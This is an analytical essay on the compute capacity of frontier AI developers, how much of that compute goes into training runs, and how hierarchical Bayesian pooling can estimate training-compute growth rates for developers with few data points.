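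Because of the same leases, SpaceX's total capacity no longer shows how much its own AI lab can use. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 1 and 2 had 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, of which about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach about 1.8 million by early 2027. Anthropic has since agreed to rent much more. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX will rise to about $3.1 billion a month when SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. If Anthropic pays the same price as Google, that would rent about 940,000 H100e. That would leave SpaceXAI with about 800,000 H100e early in 2027, after also deducting Google's chips and a small lease to the start-up Reflection AI. SpaceXAI's capacity would have grown only about 1.3x since the end of 2025, while the two sites' total nearly quadrupled. After the first quarter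 of 2027, either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their arrangement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceXAI's capacity could jump without SpaceX installing any new chips.

Meta, by contrast, is moving from owning its chips towards renting more of them. The cloud contracts it signed in 2025 would cost roughly $7 billion to $8 billion a year once fully delivered, if an unconfirmed deal with Oracle lasts six years like the others. At Epoch AI's price of $1.34 per H100e-hour, that would rent 600,000 to 680,000 H100e, about two thirds of the AI lab's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Delivery was slow at first. CoreWeave's accounts imply that Meta was paying it at most $800 million a year in early 2026, about a third of the full rate for its contract.

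The five developers can't keep outgrowing the rest of the industry for long. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, so the five had about 38% of the total. If their capacity kept growing 4.2x a year and the world's kept growing 3x, they would be using every AI chip in the world before the end of 2028. Before then, either their growth must slow or chip production must speed up.

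## How much of a developer's compute goes into training its released models?

A developer's largest training run doesn't have to grow in step with its capacity, because the run's size also depends on how many of the chips take part, for how long, and how close they come to their peak speed. In terms of the whole fleet, the hardware formula for a single run becomes

$$C = K \times f \times t \times u$$

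where *K* is the combined peak speed of all the developer's chips, *f* the fraction of the fleet used for the run, *t* the duration in seconds and *u* the utilisation. The growth factors multiply in the same way. Suppose *K* grows 4.5x in a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025. If the fraction halves, the training time grows 1.2x and utilisation stays the same, the run grows only 4.5 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.7x. An analyst who treats capacity growth as growth in training compute is assuming that the product of *f*, *t* and *u* never changes.

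GPT-4.5 is one of the few closed models for which outsiders have estimated all four quantities. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. The geometric midpoints are 63,000 chips and 122 days. Interpolating between Epoch AI's year-end estimates gives OpenAI a fleet of roughly 200,000 H100e that summer, so the run used about 30% of it. At their 16-bit peak speed, the chips would have performed 6.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. Epoch AI's higher estimate for the model, 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, implies a utilisation of 32%, while its lower estimate, 6.4 × 10²⁵, implies 10%. Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest duration, the lower estimate implies 21%. The hardware evidence favours the higher estimate, although Epoch AI may have used some of the same evidence to produce it.

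The cluster size is uncertain. Epoch AI's range comes from studies of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. But Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster had enough compute and that OpenAI had to train across several. If some of those were outside Goodyear, the run may have used more chips than Epoch AI assumed.

When *t* is in years, the product of *f*, *t* and *u* is the run's compute as a share of what the fleet could do in a year at peak speed. The table shows this share for four models, using the developer's capacity at the end of the year before release.

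| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Fleet (H100e) | Share of a year at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 1–5 × 10²⁵ | 103,000 | 0.3%–1.6% |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 384,000 | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 209,000 | 0.5% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 203,000 | 7.9% |

Anthropic and xAI had chip fleets of almost the same size at the end of 2024, yet Grok 4 took about 15 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Part of the gap may be estimation error, since Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cut the factor to 5. Timing matters too, because Anthropic probably trained its model in 2024 with a smaller fleet and xAI added chips during 2025. Even so, fleet size is a poor guide to which company has trained the larger model.

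### Final runs as a share of research spending

Much of a developer's research compute goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and abandoned models rather than to training the models it releases. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which reported their research and development (R&D) compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

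| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Releases counted | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | April 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | January to December 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu converted the training compute of each model released by MiniMax and Z.ai into dollars, using assumed ranges for utilisation and the price of a chip-hour. Most of the compute figures came from Epoch AI's database. Denain and Wu matched spending to models released one quarter later, because a developer pays for a training run months before it releases the model.

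That lag strongly affects OpenAI's share. GPT-4.5 came out about five months after its training probably ended, only weeks before the cutoff for releases. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, duration and price, training it cost about $390 million, or some 80% of the $480 million attributed to final runs. With no lag, GPT-4.5 would count towards 2025 and OpenAI's share for 2024 would fall to about 2%. When a developer trains one very large model every year or two, its final-run share will swing widely from year to year, even if its research practices stay the same.

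The $5 billion for OpenAI also depends partly on an assumption. Investor documents from September 2024, seen by journalists, listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" (spread in OpenAI's accounts) over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research compute. If the period were four years, R&D compute would be $7 billion and the final-run share 6.9%.

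Denain and Wu don't give intervals for the three main shares, but we can calculate rough ones from their assumptions. They assign 80% probability to a pretraining utilisation of 15% to 35%, and likewise to a price of $1.50 to $3.00. Each simulation applies the same utilisation and price to every model, so the errors don't average out. Uncertainty in those two inputs alone gives 90% intervals that extend about a factor of 2 either way, or 6% to 25% for Z.ai and 11% to 46% for MiniMax. For OpenAI, uncertainty in the chip count, duration and price of GPT-4.5 gives a slightly wider range, about 3% to 18% from that model alone.

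MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2% (6.4% to 23.5%), close to the other two companies' shares. This is a lower bound, because R&D spending on Hailuo remains in the total. The total is also in doubt, because Denain and Wu give $141 million for twelve months, while Epoch AI elsewhere gives $142 million for only the last nine of them. Both figures can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024. If it had spent at the nine-month rate throughout, the twelve-month total would be $189 million and the final-run share 17%. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its reported R&D compute leaves out hardware it owns.

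All these figures are shares of spending. Final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments waste more chip time through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's final runs reached twice the utilisation of its other R&D work, they would account for 17.5% of its R&D operations instead of 9.6%.

Denain and Wu considered whether followers need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, which would raise the share of their compute that goes to final training runs. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai doesn't. With three companies and errors this large, there is little reason to assume a higher share for a developer just because it is behind.

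### Research and serving users

A developer must also divide its fleet between R&D and inference (running finished models for users). According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, so R&D took 74% of the total. In 2025 the split was about even. If these shares also applied at the end of each year, OpenAI's R&D capacity grew about 3.1x in 2025, compared with 4.5x for its whole fleet.

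Anthropic's compute spending has shifted in the opposite direction from OpenAI's. Tom's Hardware calculates from the company's prospectus that serving customers took at most 44% of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and 27% a year later. Total compute spending grew 3.8x over that year, while spending on training, research and internal use grew about 4.9x, from $1.20 billion to $5.93 billion. An analyst who applied OpenAI's shift to Anthropic would therefore adjust the growth rate in the wrong direction.

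The Anthropic figures don't separate training from other uses, such as employees' use of Claude, which may have grown quickly. The company treats its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, citing the Financial Times, also reports that about a quarter of Anthropic's capacity serves paying customers, but it attributes all the rest to research and training.

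The commentator Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, argues that developers would rather not let inference take a growing share of their compute, because they earn revenue from current models in order to train better ones. Anthropic's recent figures fit that argument but OpenAI's don't, and Dwarkesh thinks inference now takes close to half of OpenAI's compute or more. The smaller companies devote even more to research. In 2025, R&D took 79% of MiniMax's compute spending over nine months and 95% of Z.ai's over six.

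Even accurate spending records can be misleading about research compute. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. To turn either rate into growth in research compute, an analyst needs to know how research's share of that company's compute spending is changing.

### Training time and utilisation

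Epoch AI estimates that training times have grown 1.4x a year since 2020 (90% interval: 1.3x to 1.5x), based on a line fitted to 38 language models that were each among the five largest when they came out. A separate Epoch AI analysis of models from 2018 onwards gives 1.5x. Training time accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018.

This growth probably can't continue for long. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date. If it trains for *T* years, it has to start *T* years earlier, with the chips and methods of that time. When chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the useful output of the run is proportional to

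$$T\,e^{-gT}$$

which is largest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and that hardware gives 1.35x more computing power per dollar each year. Then *g* is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, and the best training time is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That matches Epoch AI's median estimate, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI expects training times to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. GPT-4.5's four months or so would reach it at about the same time if OpenAI's training times grew 1.4x a year from that model's release.

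If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then slow from 5x to 3.6x a year. A developer could compensate by using more of its fleet for the run or spreading training across more sites. In the identity, *f* would rise as *t* stopped growing, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate the past trend of either one alone.

There is much less evidence on utilisation. Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and estimated growth of 1.1x a year, with an interval of 1.0x to 1.2x, so utilisation may not have grown at all. It left utilisation out of its analysis of what drives compute growth. Utilisation could easily have been falling recently, because reinforcement learning (RL) uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Suppose a developer that had only done pretraining, at 30% utilisation, began spending half its chip-hours on RL at 10%. Its average utilisation would fall to 20%,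 and it would perform a third fewer operations with the same chip-hours.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI has published no compute figure for either model, so Epoch AI inferred that GPT-5 took less compute from how OpenAI trained its models in 2024 and 2025. Until around September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stages that include RL. Researchers then developed methods for training reasoning models that made extra post-training unusually productive. Epoch AI estimates that developers using these methods could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

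In Epoch AI's example, which uses illustrative amounts, a model cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training would give similar performance, so the total cost falls about ninefold. The tenfold reduction in pretraining is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks. Epoch AI also says that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million.

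OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI argues OpenAI didn't have the time or the data. Large-scale post-training requires many experiments and many high-quality tasks, and each experiment takes longer and costs more on a bigger model. Anthropic's models were also ahead at coding, and Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness there as "a big disaster". A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a larger one.

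This explanation is plausible, and under it the smaller run doesn't suggest that OpenAI was short of compute overall. Reported projections showed its R&D compute spending rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. If final runs had cost $480 million in both years, their share of R&D compute spending would have fallen from 9.6% to 5.3%.

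Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary and predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training compute can grow very fast while it is small, by tenfold every four months according to one estimate that Epoch AI cites. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining compute after eight months. The model's total compute would rise by 9% in the first four months and 82% in the next four. A single straight line on a log scale would fit neither period well, and growth that fast couldn't continue for long once post-training dominated the total.

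### The largest run and the newest flagship

After GPT-5, OpenAI's compute trend depends on whether an analyst tracks the largest training run to date or the compute used for the newest flagship model. GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, which would lower the flagship series but leave GPT-4.5 as the largest run. From GPT-4's release to GPT-5's, the largest run grew tenfold, or 2.6x a year. If GPT-5 took three times as much compute as GPT-4, a figure chosen only for illustration, the flagship series grew 1.6x a year over the same period.

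The two series have diverged across the industry as well. Epoch AI found that by September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. That is growth of less than 1.6x a year, while Epoch AI estimated that compute for the most compute-intensive models grew 5x a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform the best models from other companies.

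The flagship series shows how much compute a developer puts into its main product better than the largest run does, but its trend reflects choices about model size as well as growth. Fitting one line to a mixture of record runs and flagships, depending on which figures are available, gives a rate that doesn't describe the growth of either series.

### Linking capacity to run size

A statistical model can use capacity data without assuming that runs grow at the same rate. Let *K_y* now be the number of operations the fleet could perform in year *y* at peak speed, and *ρ_y* the share of them that goes into the largest run of that year. Then

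$$\log_{10} C_y = \log_{10} K_y + \log_{10}\rho_y$$

$$\log_{10}\rho_y = \log_{10}\rho_{y-1} + \delta + \eta_y$$

where *δ* is the average yearly drift in the share and *η_y* a random change with a mean of zero. A model with a constant ratio sets both to zero. The evidence supports neither restriction. OpenAI's share may have risen severalfold between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and then its capacity grew 4.5x while its next flagship shrank. The drift also shouldn't be the same for every developer, given that OpenAI and Anthropic have moved their compute in opposite directions between research and inference.

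Suppose the random yearly change in the share has a standard deviation of a factor of two, a moderate assumption given OpenAI's record, and the share has no drift. If capacity grows exactly 4.5x a year, the 90% interval for growth in the training run's compute is 1.4x to 14x over one year. Over three years, some of the random changes cancel, and the interval for average growth narrows to 2.3x to 8.7x a year. Drift shifts the yearly growth rate by the same factor however long the record is. If the share shrinks by a fifth every year, capacity growth of 4.5x a year means the training run's compute grows 3.6x a year.

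Capacity sets a firmer limit on the size of a run. A run can't use more than the whole fleet and is unlikely to last much longer than nine months or exceed 50% utilisation, so *ρ* should stay below about 0.36. For OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, this limit allows a run of up to 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At GPT-4.5's share of 1.8%, the same fleet would produce a run of about 10²⁷ FLOP, about a twentieth of that limit.

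## How does a pooled model help when a developer has few data points?

Anthropic has only four dated training-compute estimates, and a line fitted to them gives a 90% interval for growth of 1.2x to 11x a year. Capacity records alone can't determine the growth rate, because the share of capacity used for the largest run changes from year to year. A pooled model adds information from other developers. Frontier companies buy chips from the same few suppliers and react to one another's releases, so their growth rates are probably related, though it's unclear how closely.

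Fitting a growth rate to each developer separately makes no use of data on the others, so the estimate for a company with two or three AI models is nearly worthless. Fitting one common rate to all developers gives a precise estimate but assumes that training compute grows equally fast at every company. Partial pooling is a compromise in which each developer's estimate is a weighted average of its own rate and the group's, and the group's rate counts for more when the developer's own data are poor. Statisticians call this movement towards the group's rate shrinkage, and the model that produces it a hierarchical model.

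Nobody appears to have published a hierarchical model of AI developers' compute growth, but researchers use similar methods for test results. HiBayES, a statistical framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), fits hierarchical models to AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points. Epoch AI's *Publications* page also lists a November 2026 report on switching its Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, to a Bayesian model. The calculations below apply hierarchical modeling to growth rates as illustrations, not established estimates.

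### The model and the shrinkage weight

For model *i* of developer *j*, released at time *t*<sub>ij</sub>, the hierarchical model is

$$y_{ij} = x_{ij} + e_{ij}, \qquad e_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Normal}(0,\ \sigma_{ij}^2)$$

$$x_{ij} = a_j + b_j\,t_{ij} + u_{ij}, \qquad u_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Normal}(0,\ \omega^2)$$

$$b_j \sim \mathrm{Normal}(\mu,\ \tau^2)$$

In the first line, the observed log compute *y* equals the true log compute *x* plus a measurement error, whose size *σ* can differ from model to model. In the second line, true log compute follows the developer's own trend, with scatter *ω* around it. The third line connects the developers by drawing each one's slope *b*<sub>j</sub> from a common distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *τ*, the between-developer spread. The starting levels *a*<sub>j</sub> have no common distribution here, so a developer with little compute can have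 the same growth rate as one with a lot.

On a natural-log scale, a slope of 1.61 means growth of 5x a year, and a *τ* of 0.3 means that one standard deviation multiplies or divides the growth rate by 1.35. If the group's central rate is 5.4x a year, training compute grows between 3.3x and 8.8x a year at about 90% of developers.

An analyst who already has a fitted slope for each developer can skip the individual models. Let *b̂* be a developer's fitted slope and *s* its standard error, which should reflect both measurement error and scatter. If *μ* and *τ* are known, the probability of a true slope *b* is proportional to

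$$\exp\left[-\frac{(\hat b-b)^2}{2s^2}-\frac{(b-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}\right]$$

The most probable value is the one at which the two pulls on *b* balance, so that (*b̂* − *b*)/*s*² equals (*b* − *μ*)/*τ*². Solving for *b* gives

$$b = (1-B)\,\hat b + B\,\mu, \qquad B = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}$$

*B* is the shrinkage weight, the share of the estimate that comes from the group. It equals one half when the developer's own error, *s*, is as large as the spread between developers, *τ*. If *τ* is zero, *B* is 1 and every developer's estimate is the common rate. As *τ* becomes very large, *B* approaches zero and each estimate approaches the developer's separate fit. The variance of the pooled estimate is *s*²*τ*²/(*s*² + *τ*²), which is always smaller than *s*².

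### Evidence from baseball, epidemiology and schools

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested shrinkage on 18 baseball players. They used the players' batting averages after 45 attempts each in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. All the players had the same number of attempts, so they all had the same *B*, which came out at 0.79. The pooled predictions had a total squared error of 5.0, compared with 17.6 for the players' early averages, and were more accurate for 15 of the 18 players.

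AI developers differ in how much data they have, so a better comparison is the same paper's study of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above the expected level, but its standard error was 30 percentage points, and shrinkage reduced its estimate to 3.5% above. The city with the second-highest rate was 21% above, with a standard error of only 4 points, and its estimate fell only to 19%. The two cities switched order because the first one's result was mostly noise. Ranking developers by their separately fitted growth rates could be misleading for the same reason.

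These results are also supported by a theorem that applies when estimating three or more quantities. Whatever the true values are, a shrinkage method devised by the statistician Charles Stein has a lower expected total squared error than the separate averages (Efron and Morris, 1977). The estimate for any one player, city or company can still get worse.

The best-known teaching example of a pooled model, from Rubin (1981), has nearly the same structure as the problem of estimating developers' growth. Eight schools ran randomised experiments on whether coaching raised scores on the verbal part of the SAT, a US college admissions test. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) explains that each school's effect is a slope from a regression on its own students, adjusted for their earlier scores. The hierarchical model then treats the eight slopes as data,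 each with its own error. For developers, the slope is growth per year and AI models take the place of students, though there are far fewer models per developer than students per school.

### Pooling the three 2024 slopes

In May 2024, Epoch AI fitted separate training compute trends for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A pooled estimate can weight each slope by 1/*s*², where *s* is the slope's standard error, calculated by dividing the width of its 90% interval on the log scale by 3.29.

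| Developer | Growth per year | Log growth | *s* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.3x | 1.67 | 0.43 | 5.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9x | 1.59 | 0.14 | 48.3 |
| Meta | 7.1x | 1.96 | 0.23 | 19.6 |

The weighted average is 1.69, or 5.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.5x to 6.6x. Google DeepMind accounts for two thirds of the weight because it has the longest record and the narrowest interval. OpenAI, with 7% of the weight, has little effect on the average.

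A heterogeneity statistic measures whether the three slopes differ by more than their errors would explain:

$$Q = \sum_j \frac{(\hat b_j-\hat\mu)^2}{s_j^2}$$

If all the developers had the same true growth rate, *Q* would on average equal the number of developers minus one, which is 2 here. The actual value is 1.9, so the usual estimate of *τ* is zero. Meta contributes 1.4 of the 1.9. If Meta's interval is really an 80% interval, the common rate falls slightly, to 5.3x, and *Q* falls to 1.3.

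But data from three developers can't show that the true spread is zero. Adding *τ*² to each variance makes *Q* smaller, but *Q* becomes implausibly small (a value that low would occur less than 5% of the time) only once *τ* exceeds about 0.83. The three slopes are therefore compatible both with identical growth rates and with a spread so wide that 90% of developers would grow between 1.4x and 21x a year.

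With *τ* set to 0.3, the developers' weights become more equal, because even a perfectly measured developer is only one draw from the group. The central rate rises to 5.7x, and the pooled estimates are 5.6x for OpenAI, 5.0x for Google DeepMind and 6.5x for Meta. For a developer with no data, the estimate would be 5.7x, with an interval of 3.1x to 11x.

### A newcomer with two models

Now suppose a new company has released two models 18 months apart, and its training compute appears to have grown 10x a year. Each compute estimate has a 90% interval of a factor of 2 either way, so its standard error on the log scale is ln 2/1.645, or 0.42. The standard error of the slope is

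$$s = \frac{0.42\times\sqrt{2}}{1.5} = 0.40$$

Estimated from its own data alone, the company's growth rate has a 90% interval of 5.2x to 19x a year. With *τ* at 0.3, the shrinkage weight on the group mean is 0.158/(0.158 + 0.090), or 0.64. The pooled log growth is then 0.36 × 2.30 + 0.64 × 1.69 = 1.91, which is about 6.8x a year, with an interval of 4.6x to 10x. Over five years, the separate interval would cover a 690-fold range of outcomes, compared with 51-fold for the pooled one.

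The result depends on *τ*, so it's worth trying several values. The table keeps the group's rate at 5.4x.

| *τ* | Weight on the group | Newcomer's growth | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 5.6x | 4.8x–6.6x |
| 0.3 | 64% | 6.8x | 4.6x–10x |
| 0.5 | 39% | 7.9x | 4.7x–13x |
| 1.0 | 14% | 9.2x | 5.0x–17x |
| No pooling | 0% | 10x | 5.2x–19x |

Small values of *τ* give narrow intervals, but the precision comes from assuming that developers are alike, not from anything known about the newcomer. The lower end of the interval barely changes across the table, so pooling mainly rules out the very high growth rates that two uncertain estimates can't exclude.

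The simple calculation pulls the newcomer's estimate slightly too far toward the group's rate, because it treats that rate as exactly 5.4x. When the group's rate is instead estimated along with everything else, using data from the three established developers and the newcomer, the newcomer's estimate is 7.4x, with an interval of 4.7x to 12x.

However, an accuracy of a factor of 2 is better than even Epoch AI's Confident grade. If the compute estimates are accurate only to a factor of 3, the interval from the newcomer's data alone is 3.5x to 28x, and the pooled estimate is 6.1x (3.9x to 9.5x), again with the group's rate held at 5.4x. Scatter around the trend has a similar effect. If the compute estimates are accurate to a factor of 2 but models scatter around the trend by 0.3 orders of magnitude, the pooled estimate is 5.9x.

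A third model released another 18 months later would halve the newcomer's standard error and cut the group's weight from 64% to 30%. The group matters a lot for a company's first two or three models and much less once the company has several years of releases.

### Pooling the five capacity factors

The same method works for the growth in compute capacity during 2025. It uses Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 and treats all their errors as independent, which is not entirely true.

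With *τ* at zero, the common growth rate is 3.7x (3.1x to 4.3x). *Q* is 4.3 on 4 degrees of freedom, so there is again no clear sign that the developers differ. The usual estimate of *τ*, based on how far *Q* exceeds 4, is only 0.07. With *τ* at 0.3, the common rate is 4.0x (3.0x to 5.5x), and the individual estimates are as follows.

| Developer | Separate estimate | Weight on the group | Pooled estimate | 90% interval |
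|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.5x | 39% | 4.3x | 3.1x–6.1x |
| Anthropic | 5.7x | 51% | 4.8x | 3.2x–7.0x |
| Google DeepMind | 3.8x | 72% | 4.0x | 2.5x–6.4x |
| Meta | 4.0x | 74% | 4.0x | 2.5x–6.6x |
| SpaceXAI | 3.1x | 17% | 3.3x | 2.7x–4.0x |

Meta's central estimate was already at the group's rate, so it doesn't change, but the upper limit drops from 9.3x to 6.6x. Anthropic's estimate moves the most because it started furthest above the group and has a fairly wide interval.

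The common rate is lower at *τ* = 0 than at 0.3 because of SpaceXAI. Its chip counts are so precise that it gets 61% of the weight at *τ* = 0, compared with 34% at 0.3. The estimate at *τ* = 0 therefore depends largely on the chip count of one company, which is not a typical AI developer. With the lower SpaceXAI figure from Epoch AI's announcement of the estimates, the common rate falls to 3.5x at *τ* = 0 but stays at 4.0x at 0.3. A moderate *τ* makes the result less sensitive to any one developer.

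The five growth factors cover a single year, so their spread includes temporary differences, such as a large data centre opening in December instead of January. The spread in long-run growth rates should be smaller. The 4.0x figure also measures growth in computing capacity rather than in the largest training runs.

### Why a few developers say little about the spread

Estimating *τ* from three developers is like estimating a standard deviation from three observations. Even if their growth rates were known exactly, a 90% interval for *τ* would run from 0.6 to 4.4 times the estimate. With five developers it would run from 0.6 to 2.4 times, and with twenty from 0.8 to 1.4 times. In practice the growth rates are estimated with error, which makes *τ* more uncertain still.

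A Bayesian analysis therefore needs a prior for *τ*, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before looking at the data. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) found that some priors meant to be neutral strongly affect the answer when there are few groups. Gelman pointed out that the data can never rule out a *τ* of zero, so they can't correct a prior that puts too much probability near zero.

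Gelman mainly criticized the inverse-gamma prior for *τ*², which was popular because it made computation easy. Analysts usually set both of its parameters to a tiny value such as 0.001. Gelman showed that the exact value affects the result whenever small values of *τ* fit the data, though analysts had assumed it wouldn't. In the eight schools example, a uniform prior left any *τ* below about 20 test points plausible, with some chance of larger values, while two inverse-gamma priors with different parameters constrained *τ* heavily.

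The uniform prior has the opposite problem. It needs at least three groups to give a usable result, and Gelman worried that with four or five groups it would allow very large values of *τ* and so produce too little shrinkage. With the three 2024 slopes, the uniform prior gives a median *τ* of 0.40, but a 5% chance that *τ* exceeds about 4.9. If *τ* were 4.9, a difference of one standard deviation would multiply a company's yearly growth by more than 100.

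For small numbers of groups, Gelman recommended a half-*t* prior, which gives moderate values more probability but still leaves some for large ones. The best-known half-*t* prior is the half-Cauchy. Polson and Scott also argued, in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* (2012), that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default. A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favours the half-normal with a scale of 1, which has a thinner tail.

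The table shows how these priors affect the newcomer, using the three 2024 slopes and the newcomer's own growth rate of 10x. The model estimates the group's rate and *τ* at the same time.

| Prior | Median *τ* | 95% of the probability is below | Newcomer's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on *τ* | 0.33 | 1.5 | 7.5x |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 7.3x |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 7.2x |
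| Half-normal, scale 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 6.7x |
| Inverse-gamma, both parameters 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 6.7x |
| Inverse-gamma, both parameters 0.000001 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 6.2x |

The median *τ* varies by a factor of ten across the priors, while the newcomer's estimate only ranges from 6.2x to 7.5x. The choice of prior therefore matters little for a rough growth rate for one company, but it mostly determines the estimate of how much developers differ. The last two rows also confirm Gelman's complaint. Both inverse-gamma priors are supposed to be uninformative, yet switching from one to the other changes the median *τ* from 0.16 to 0.03.

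A scale of 1 also allows growth rates to vary very widely. With a *τ* of 1 and a central rate of 5.4x a year, a third of developers would have growth rates below 2.0x or above 15x a year. A half-normal prior with a scale between 0.3 and 0.5 seems more reasonable for established developers, but this is a judgement, so an analyst should report results for several scales.

Treating the usual point estimate of *τ* as exact would be worse. For the three 2024 slopes that estimate is zero, which would give every developer the same growth rate and a falsely narrow interval. The 2018 blog post describes priors that keep the point estimate above zero but still let it come close if the data support that.

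The prior can also come from similar collections of data. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* does this for a randomised trial of how AI affects software developers' productivity. A single trial can't show how much results would vary between studies, so the post estimates typical variation from earlier sets of trials, including 276 medical meta-analyses, and uses that as the prior. For compute growth, an analyst could measure how much growth in computing expenditure varies between cloud companies, or between the research groups in Epoch AI's database before 2020. It's unclear how well either estimate would apply to today's AI developers.

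### Whether developers are exchangeable

Drawing every slope from one distribution assumes that the developers are exchangeable. This doesn't mean that they grow at the same rate. It means that before seeing their compute figures, the analyst has no reason to expect one to grow faster than another. For AI developers there are at least some reasons to expect differences, and the model can include them as covariates:

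$$b_j \sim \mathrm{Normal}(\mu+\gamma z_j,\ \tau^2)$$

Here *z*<sub>j</sub> is a characteristic of the developer, for example 1 for a late entrant and 0 for the others, and *γ* is its effect on log growth.

Including a late entrant that is catching up can make growth rates look much more varied across developers, which reduces the shrinkage of all the other developers' estimates. Pooling the more recent separate fits for six developers, which use data up to September 2025, gives a *Q* of 24 on 5 degrees of freedom, far more than chance would explain, and a *τ* of about 0.43. Nearly all of the excess variation comes from xAI, whose training compute grew by an estimated 26x a year. Without xAI, *Q* is 6.0 on 4 degrees of freedom and *τ* is about 0.14, a third as large. These figures are rough because the standard errors rest on as few as four models.

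Adding a covariate for late entrants doesn't solve the problem if xAI is the only one, because *γ* would absorb xAI's unusual growth, which has the same effect as leaving the company out. A better model would let growth depend on how far the developer is behind the frontier, so that the extra growth fades as it catches up. Epoch AI found this pattern for language models as a whole, whose compute growth slowed once they caught up with the largest systems in other fields.

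A Chinese developer's pooled estimate can depend more on the choice of group than on the developer's own data. DeepSeek's separate estimate is 6.8x a year, with an interval of 0.7x to 69x. Because that interval is so wide, the group gets 96% of the weight when *τ* is 0.3. If the group is the three US developers at 5.4x, DeepSeek's pooled estimate is 5.5x. If it is Chinese language models, for which Epoch AI found 2.9x, the estimate is 3.0x. After five years at those rates, the two compute figures would differ about 20-fold.

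US export controls restrict which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, so there is a good argument for modelling Chinese developers as a separate group. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. But the model gives each developer its own starting level, so a gap in compute isn't by itself evidence of slower growth. Alibaba's separately fitted growth rate is also above the Chinese average, so a separate group would need its own estimate of how much growth rates vary, and a handful of companies is too few to estimate that well.

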